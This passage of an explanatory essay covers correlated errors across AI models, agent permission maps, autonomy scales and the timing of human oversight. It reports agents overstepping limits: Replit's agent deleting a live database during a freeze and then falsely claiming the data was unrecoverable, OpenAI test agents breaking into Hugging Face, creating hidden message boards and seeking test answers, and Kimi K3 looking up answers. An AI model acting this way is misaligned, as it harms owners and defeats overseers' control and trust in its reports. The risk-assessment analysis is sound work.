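
They traced much of the overlap to preference training, in which developers teach a model to give the kind of answer that people or other models rate highly. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. It also raised the larger version's accuracy by ten percentage points. These figures compare copies of a single model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

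I would treat 1.4 as an illustration of the formula rather than a constant of nature.

The questions all came from a collection about popular misconceptions, where models that learned from the same web pages are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without measurably reducing accuracy.

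### Hard questions or shared blind spots

When people choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart, nearly everyone who gets it wrong will pick Sydney. They make the same mistake independently, because Sydney is a tempting answer.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises roughly this objection to the HELM result. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. The baseline of one third assumes that all wrong answers are equally attractive. The paper replaces it with item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It applies the method to each answer option separately, to allow for tempting wrong answers, and then measures how much agreement is left over.

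The correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this reading, the models agree mostly because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting.

Jo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a blind spot that all the models share. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, every question in it looks hard, and the method attributes their agreement to difficulty. The researchers showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The excess correlation almost disappeared, even though these models presumably share a good deal of design and training data. It came back as they added other companies' models, because some of those could answer questions that had looked hard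 when only OpenAI's models were included.

The ten copies in the previous experiment are an extreme case. Separate runs of one model share only the model and the question, so a difficulty score fitted to those runs alone could explain all their agreement. The runs would then appear independent even though they come from the same program.

The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so a good fit is not enough reason to choose a particular baseline. For HELM, which consists mostly of commercial models, they could not tell whether the models are independent or too uniform for the test to work. The Hugging Face data were more informative because they cover a wider range of developers. Those models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to their developers than to the subjects they were good at, and the researchers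 concluded that some real monoculture exists.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has a similar problem. It found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about world events. The paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, their errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen, two people who pick random numbers between 40% and 60% without reading the questions will have errors correlated at about 0.99. The three models may well share blind spots, but a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence that they do.

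This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for counting the people a failure would hit. The count depends on raw overlap. If two models both miss a tumour, the patient is just as badly off whether the scan was hard to read or the models share a blind spot. When choosing a remedy, a different kind of check might also fail if the case is hard for everyone, but a blind spot peculiar to language models is a good reason to add a human or an older statistical tool.

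An assessor can test for shared errors without relying on leaderboards by running two models on past cases with known answers. Suppose each model misses 5% of the cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same case only 0.25% of the time, and the second model would catch 95% of the first one's mistakes. If they both miss the same 2% of cases, the second model catches only 60% of those mistakes. The same test would work for two driving systems or two trading models.

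### Twenty firms and one applicant

Hiring is the most studied example of how overlapping errors affect people. Suppose 20 firms each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If the firms choose at random and independently, the chance that an applicant gets no interview is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same ranking, they interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants get no interview.

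Kim and colleagues tested where real language models fall between these extremes. They had 20 models score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. This is more than 60 times the rate if firms chose applicants at random, but far below the 75% if they all chose the same applicants.

Not all of that 20% is a failure. Some applicants may be poor candidates whom every firm should turn down, and 20 perfect recruiters with the same vacancy would also interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the other 75%. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether firms share errors or good judgement, so one also has to check whether the right people get hired.

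In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can make hiring worse even when the algorithm is better than the recruiters it replaces. For example, suppose two firms each need one person, and three people apply, of whom only Ana can do the job. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

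At first each firm relies on its own recruiter, who ranks Ana first 60% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to rank her second or last. The firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm chooses between Ana and one remaining applicant, and its recruiter ranks her higher 70% of the time. Ana therefore gets a job with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%.

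Then a vendor offers software that ranks Ana first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. If both firms use it, they hire the top two names on a single list, so Ana gets a job 85% of the time. The software is better than either recruiter, but the firms no longer get a second opinion. Neither firm gains by going back to its recruiter. If its rival uses the software, a firm gets Ana 42.5% of the time with the software and 40.5% with its recruiter, and the software is also the better choice if the rival uses a recruiter. So both firms buy it, and each gets Ana 42.5% of the time instead of the 44% it would get if both used recruiters.

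The loss disappears if the software is good enough. In this example, it needs to put Ana first at least 76% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) set a similar condition in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that using several algorithms gives better information than sharing one, provided that the shared one is no better than any of them. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm fills one post, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each AI company. Those models had more overlapping errors than a random selection, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

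Other work on hiring markets is also fairly reassuring about the total loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on that loss and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that when every firm interviews the top names in the same ranking, they waste effort competing for the same few people, and a firm that deliberately looks further down the list can do much better.

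Applicants may even gain from a shared ranking. Peng and Garg (2023) note in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that firms fill all their posts either way, so the number of people hired stays the same. A shared ranking does change who gets hired and where. Anyone who scores well gets offers from every firm and can take the job they like best, so on average the people hired end up at firms they prefer. When many firms evaluate independently, an applicant needs to impress only one. Strong applicants almost always do, provided that extreme scoring errors are rare, so firms collectively hire better people.

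A shared ranking also reduces the advantage of sending many applications. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms chose at random. The advantage fell to about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. This helps people who lack the time or money to send 30 applications, but it's bad for a strong applicant whom the shared model misjudges, since applying elsewhere is the usual way to get round one bad decision.

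Peng and Garg leave open what happens when the shared errors fall on a particular group. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe one way this can happen. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand has an unusual background, and several vendors train their models on the same 1,000 past applications. The chance that none of those applications comes from such a person is 37% (0.999^1000). If none does, every model may reject the whole group and still score well on overall accuracy. Retraining on the same records with different random settings cannot supply the missing information. With 5,000 records, the chance that the group is missing falls to 0.7%. An assessor counting suppliers should therefore also ask where each got its training data.

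## Listing what the system can do without a person's approval

How much damage a shared weakness could do in any one place depends on what the system can do without a person's approval. An assessor can't work out that damage from a count of who shares the weakness.

An assessor can list everything a thermostat does without a person's approval by reading its code. The program reads a temperature and turns the boiler on or off. A script that copies a database every night and deletes copies older than 30 days takes longer to read, but the list of its actions is still short.

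Nobody can write a complete list of what an AI agent can do without a person's approval, because its owner gives it a goal, such as settling a customer's complaint, and the language model picks the steps as it goes. An agent that takes 20 steps and can use any of ten tools at each one has 10^20 possible sequences of tool calls, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability to choose the steps "solution autonomy" and contrasts it with "goal autonomy", which only the human user has.

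The assessor lists the agent's permissions, as security staff have long done for ordinary programs. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says a program should have only the permissions its job requires. For a script, the list shows what could happen if someone attacked it or made a mistake in the code. A nightly script's account may have permission to delete the whole database, even though the script never does so in normal operation. An agent, however, might use any of its permissions during ordinary work. For example, it might delete data because that looked like a sensible step.

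### Mapping the permissions

Suppose a furniture shop has an agent that answers customers' email. The assessor first lists every tool the agent can use, every source it reads and every credential it holds, meaning a password or key to an account. Next, the assessor marks the actions that nobody can undo and those that a stranger could trigger by writing something the agent will read. The shop can then decide which actions need a person's approval.

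| The agent can | Using | Can the shop undo it? | Can a stranger's text trigger it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customers' email | Shared mailbox | Nothing to undo | Yes | Allow |
| Look up an order | Full-access database account | Not if details leave the shop | Yes | Switch to a read-only account, limited to that customer's orders |
| Send a reply | Shared mailbox | No | Yes | Allow to the address on the order; ask for any other |
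| Refund a payment | Payment account | Rarely | Yes | Allow up to £20 to the original card; ask above that |
| Delete a customer's record | Full-access database account | Only from a backup | Yes | Remove |

The shop never meant the agent to delete records. The agent can do so only because someone gave it an existing database account, so the map needs a column for credentials. Removing the permission is better than adding an approval, because nobody then has to remember to refuse each deletion. The £20 refund limit also needs a daily total, because 1,000 refunds of £20 would cost the shop £20,000.

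A tool's name may not show how much an agent can do with it. An agent that is allowed to run Python programs can do nearly anything its account allows by writing a program. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has a similar warning about agents that operate a computer screen, which can do whatever a person could do with the same computer and browser. Such an agent's list of tools might contain only "browser", so the assessor has to list the accounts that are signed in.

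Every row in the table has a "yes" under strangers' text because the agent reads email from the public, and a prompt injection in one message can affect any tool the agent uses afterwards. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send data out. The shop could break up this combination by using two agents, one that reads the email and another that issues refunds from a form with fixed fields. IMDA notes that each agent can have its own defined permissions.

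Governments broadly agree on which actions should require a person's approval. IMDA recommends it for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, discusses privilege first among the five classes of risk in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In July, ASD (2026) recommended giving agents only the permissions they need for approved tasks and keeping human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Neither recommendation settles whether a £20 refund is high-impact, so the shop has to decide.

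### Three scales of autonomy

Several groups have published scales for how much an AI system can do without a person's approval, with levels between nothing and everything. Such scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Engineers later devised similar scales for self-driving cars.

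*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user, as operator, plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the two collaborate, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about preferences. At level 4 the user only approves consequential actions or supplies something the agent lacks, such as a password. At level 5 the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot steer it.

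Anyone can place a product on this scale by asking what the user has to do. The scale also separates an agent's autonomy from the tools it has. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. It can do far less than a web-browsing agent that keeps asking for feedback, but it has more autonomy. The ARC framework uses these levels to classify risk.

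An agent's level on this scale is therefore a poor guide to the damage it could do. The shop's agent is at level 4 whether it has to ask for approval above £20 or above £20,000. IMDA addresses this with two measures. "Action-space" is what the agent can reach and whether it can change things there or only read them. "Autonomy" covers how detailed its instructions are and how far people are involved, in four steps adapted from Feng and colleagues. This scheme is better for a risk assessment because the permission map supplies the first measure directly.

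*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels by what the agent can carry out:

- A0: observe only.
- A1: analyse and recommend, without being able to cause any consequential effect.
- A2: take a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms it.
- A3: act alone within set limits.
- A4: act alone and also hand some of its authority to other agents.

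The shop's agent would be at A3 for small refunds and A2 for large ones. Each level corresponds to something a program can enforce, so the scale is useful to whoever writes the access rules. A4 also covers the easily missed case where an agent with modest permissions passes work to another agent. The scheme dates only from November 2026, and its designers do not present it as universal.

An assessor also has to check that a product operates at its stated level. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes inspecting the agent's code, which is cheaper and safer than running it. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how the agent and the user interact. They suggest giving the agent a task with no help, then increasing the help until it succeeds. But an agent may fail alone either because it waits for approval or because it is bad at the task, so an incompetent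 agent that never asks for approval could get a misleadingly low level.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, and had told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

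The column for strangers' text would not have helped, because there was no attacker, but the rest of the map would have. The agent had a command line and a working credential for the live database, and it needed no approval to delete data, which was at best hard to undo. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the language model. Lemkin thought he was an approver, level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, but he was an observer because the agent's credentials let it act without him.

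The agent afterwards generated claims that it had panicked and that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning may be unrelated to the truth, and the same caution applies to its advice on recovery. An assessor should restore a backup beforehand to find out what can be reversed.

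Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Many software companies already separate these databases for their human programmers, who can also delete live data by mistake. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab removed the wrong database directory, and the company lost about six hours of customer data.

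### Agent accidents in 2026

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three near misses among Anthropic's own staff involving Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

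An automated check blocked all three actions. None involved an attacker, and each would have looked like progress on the task. An assessor could have listed "publish outside the company", "stop other people's jobs" and "grant administrator rights" as actions the agent could attempt, even though the particular steps were unpredictable.

The most serious accidents of the summer happened while developers were testing their models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several, including three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of those went undetected for months. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looked up the answers to its test through an internet connection that its testers had not meant to provide. In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10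 of 122 test runs (*Incident Report*, 2026).

A complete permission map would have included the internet connection that Kimi K3 used. But an agent can get past even the limits on a complete map. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, by exploiting a vulnerability that nobody knew about. A list of permissions limits an agent only as long as the software that enforces it has no vulnerability the agent can find, and the best agents are now good at finding them. Most companies' agents have no reason to look for one, but an agent with a hard task and plenty of time might.

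### One flaw with two ratings

In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security published a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can read pages and act in accounts where the user is signed in. Another extension with access to Claude's website could fake the click that starts one of nine preset tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. This was one of four attacks on agents that research teams published within about ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

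By default, Claude for Chrome requires the user to click an approval box before it acts. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or "high", in that mode. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran with no prompt, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6, or "critical", although the code and the forged click were the same.

The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that the flaw was present whichever Claude model the user chose. The extension did not check whether a click came from a real person, an ordinary bug that Manifold said one line of code would fix. Anthropic had known about it since May, but there was no patch as of 14 July. In the meantime, users could switch the approvals back on, which restored the lower rating but left the flaw in place.

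There was no CVE entry either, so an assessor who relied on the catalogue would have found neither score. Manifold also found that the extension took its approval mode from the web address used to open its side panel. Only the extension could write that address at the time, but a later bug might let someone else do so. Assessors should therefore list the approval setting on the map, along with everyone and everything that can change it.

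### How much authority users grant

Most of the data comes from programmers using Claude Code. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with experience of roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

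Anthropic's interpretation is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may well be true, and it is a sensible way to work when the system is editing a file. But watching can't replace approval for irreversible actions, because a person may step in only after the data is gone.

According to Anthropic's figures from the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules covered Python or a similar language. A user who wrote such a rule to avoid a few clicks had in effect approved almost everything, perhaps without realising it.

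### Is the degree of control a choice?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would see these settings as evidence for their view that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect control to rest mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

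The browser flaw fits this view well, since the user could lower the risk by changing one setting. The Replit deletion does too, because a company decided what the agent could access and later changed that decision. Neither measure required solving the deeper problem of making a language model follow every instruction.

Their argument depends on people continuing to choose control even when it has drawbacks for them. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic called switching off all the prompts "unsafe in most situations" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. An automated check, rather than the user, now reviews each action. Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

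The company gave safety as its main reason, arguing that people approve most prompts with little scrutiny and that the automated check catches more. It also reported that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The comparison was not controlled, so the adopters may have been more productive anyway. But Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, also for Anthropic, acknowledges the commercial problem that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

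Companies still have a good deal of choice about what needs a person's approval. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and Anthropic initially left it optional for large corporate customers. The check is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and people review the finished code in the morning. People there now approve the result instead of each step. This works for code that is not yet in use, but it would not work for payments, because the money would already have been sent by morning.

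An automated check is not the same as a person's approval, so it belongs in its own column on a permission map. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic's own announcement is more cautious. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the improved check still missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to get past it, though Anthropic says the rate in normal use would differ. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

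A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is who chooses whether to require approvals. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers found the prompts tiresome and were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. The company's actual control had started to fall short of its formal policy. Many other users keep the supplier's default. If dropping approvals raises output by anything near 25%, a firm that keeps them will be under pressure from rivals that don't, even if all of them would prefer to be careful.

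Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation and the consequences of errors already slow the adoption of AI where mistakes matter most, and they predict that this will continue. For example, regulators introduced new curbs after the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading was thought to have contributed. Programming has no equivalent of a medical-device regulator, so Claude Code isn't a fair test of their prediction. But a tool for programmers can enter a regulated industry without the checks a medical device would face. Garner Health, for instance, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

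Reed and colleagues raise a different objection. Regulators hold people responsible on the assumption that they can foresee and control risks, but someone who sets an agent's permissions controls its limits without being able to foresee what it will do within them. That person may also not know about weaknesses that the developer built in. This is a good argument for narrow permissions but a weaker one against the normal-technology view, since a shop that caps refunds at £20 and sets a daily total can work out its largest possible loss without predicting what the agent will do.

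The calculation is valid only while the settings stay the same. An assessor who mapped a small team's use of Claude Code in July 2026 would have had to redo the approval column in August because the default had changed, unless someone had locked in the old one.

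## Comparing the speed of harm with the speed of oversight

A person who approves or watches an AI system's actions can prevent harm only by stepping in early enough. An assessor can test this with a simple comparison:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Response time includes the time before anyone notices the failure. Suppose the furniture shop's agent begins refunding orders that nobody returned, and the manager reads the refund log every morning. The manager can take up to 24 hours to notice. Working out what is wrong might take ten minutes, and switching the agent off another five. If the bank pays refunds within seconds, the shop fails the test by about a day. If the shop holds all refunds until the manager has read the log, it passes without any change to the agent.

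### Where the test comes from

Engineers apply this test to motors, robots and chemical plants. In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, the limit is called the process safety time. It runs from a dangerous failure to the moment by which the protective action must be complete. *The Importance of Time*, a guide to such terms by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a robot that works without a cage and must stop before anyone can reach it. Machine-safety standards generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If the scanner that detects people takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, a person covers 0.8 metres before it stops, so the scanner must trigger when they are at least that far away, and further if the robot is moving towards them.

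A safety system may also check itself for faults only at intervals. A fault that occurs just after one check can go unnoticed until the next, so engineers count the whole interval as detection time. They add up worst-case times rather than averages. For the shop, the worst case might be a failure on the evening before a long weekend.

The car industry's equivalent is the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within this interval, and a car that hands control back to its driver must also leave the driver time to react. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement about when the hazard begins. They propose scoring the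 danger from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, speed and visibility, and ending the interval when the score passes a set threshold.

Engineers disagree about when "process safety time" ends. Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling and explodes after 20 minutes, but nothing can prevent the explosion after the first ten. The process safety time is ten minutes if it ends at the last moment when action can still work. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, ends it at the hazardous event, which makes it 20 minutes. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says people have misused the term so badly that the committee for the process industry's standard is retiring it. An assessor of an AI system should use the shorter time. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the deadline for stopping it is when the email leaves, even if the stranger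 doesn't sell the list for another month.

### Slammer and the adapting agent

Software was causing damage faster than people could respond long before anyone built an AI agent. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. At the initial rate, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down.

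The Slammer worm disrupted cash machines and airline flights before anyone could have noticed it, understood it and stopped it. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, so owners had time to prevent the infection. They would have less time today because attackers now exploit published flaws much faster.

The worm also did nothing but send the same small packet of data to random addresses. Once engineers knew what the packet looked like, they could block it everywhere with the same rule.

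An agent can change its method while people are still dealing with the previous one. In early July 2026 OpenAI's staff found that agents under test had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also happened to wipe an unauthorised message board the agents had set up there. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to leave each other messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

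### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, in which it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the staff connected the activity to Hugging Face.

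A human attacker could match the average of one action every 22 seconds for a while, but the agents did not need to sleep, and they worked in parallel. An independent investigation found that roughly 700 of them took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Even so, the harm took long enough that people could have stepped in. The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on a Saturday. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they went from their first foothold to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

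OpenAI had even longer to respond. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of hacking test. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. They had noticed the activity two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and had the means to stop the test, but they made the wrong decision, which a faster alarm would not have fixed.

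AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the attack record in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open model on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends having such a model ready before an attack, which seems sensible because finding one during an attack adds to the time to decide.

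Some security specialists think the incident looks more alarming than it was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques "mundane" and stresses that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to the article, the new element was that agents put the steps together without supervision. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that one unusual test does not indicate how often such incidents will happen.

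Both points are fair. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An assessor should not treat the intrusion as typical of a customer-service agent. But ordinary techniques can do damage before anyone responds, and a criminal who runs a capable model may turn off its safeguards.

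### How many decisions a reviewer can check

Oversight can also fail when each decision is slow but there are too many of them to review. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and five people each spend seven hours a day reviewing them. Without breaks, they have 12.6 seconds per decision. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can check 420 decisions a day. Checking all 10,000 would take about 120 reviewers.

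If each decision needs a reviewer's approval before it takes effect, the other 9,580 join a queue, and the company will be under pressure to approve them faster. If decisions take effect automatically, most go unchecked. The reviewers could concentrate on cases the system marks as uncertain, but they would miss mistakes made with high confidence. A random sample of 420 would give a useful estimate of the error rate but catch only about 4% of the errors.

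Industrial plants have had the same problem with alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites a widely used guide that recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Over seven hours, the limit for normal operation comes to 42 alarms per operator, compared with 2,000 decisions for each reviewer in the example. The comparison isn't exact, because operators have other work and reviewers may not, but it suggests how far 2,000 is from a workload that engineers consider safe.

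Many plants exceed the guide's limits too. Investigators at Esso once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* says operators who face several hundred alarms after an upset tend to acknowledge them without looking. Under IEC (2003), the official guidance on the process industry's safety standard, the credit an assessor gives for an operator's action depends on how quickly the operator has to act and how complex the task is. A company that lists "human review" as a safeguard for its AI system should have to justify it in the same way.

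### Automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to form their own opinion. People often accept a machine's advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to flag an event. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events.

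Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

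The effect is often smaller. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of automation bias, many of them about computer advice to clinicians, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Those older systems were not learned models like today's, so automation bias is another problem that AI has inherited from earlier software. A language model may make it worse by giving a fluent reason for every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

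An assessor can measure the bias by planting known errors in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted errors, the company should expect them to catch about a fifth of similar real ones, regardless of its written procedure. The planted errors must look like the system's real mistakes, or the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

### Claims denied in batches

Claim reviews at the American insurer Cigna are an extreme example of nominal review. In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a program called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna would pay for and passed mismatches to a company doctor to reject. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two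 months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that denying a batch of 50 claims took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, so the doctors could not have read the files in the time recorded. Patients could appeal, so the denials were reversible in principle, but the reporters found that Cigna had expected only about 5% to do so.

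Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment to doctors for common, low-cost procedures, and that the checks came after treatment and so denied nobody care. It also said the tool did not use AI, which seems correct, since matching codes against a list needs only ordinary software. The case is therefore evidence about what happens to human review at high volume, not about learned models. A learned model could bring the same problem to decisions that no fixed list covers, such as whether a patient still needs a place in a nursing home.

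### What the law requires of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

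The article sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions per person. A regulator could still argue that 12.6 seconds is too little for "effective" oversight, especially as the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough colleagues, but the Act does not specify how many reviewers a company must hire.

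The Act does require more checking for one use, identifying people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera against a database. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. With 10,000 matches a day and the same five reviewers, each check would get 6.3 seconds. The second check is still useful if the two people work independently, but the company would need twice as many reviewers to spend as long on each check as it could with one check per match.

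These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a tool like Cigna's would probably fall outside Article 14. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, and the high-risk uses it lists for private health insurance are pricing and risk assessment, not claims.

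Reed and colleagues point out that where AI only recommends, current regulation leaves it to firms to prevent rubber-stamping through training and organisational processes. Training may help reviewers resist bad advice, but to give them more than 12.6 seconds, the firm would have to hire more people or make fewer decisions. For AI that acts on its own, Reed and colleagues think supervising firms after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. That matters most where the damage is permanent, because a regulator can do less to remedy a death than a loss that can be refunded.

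### Maven and the strike on Minab

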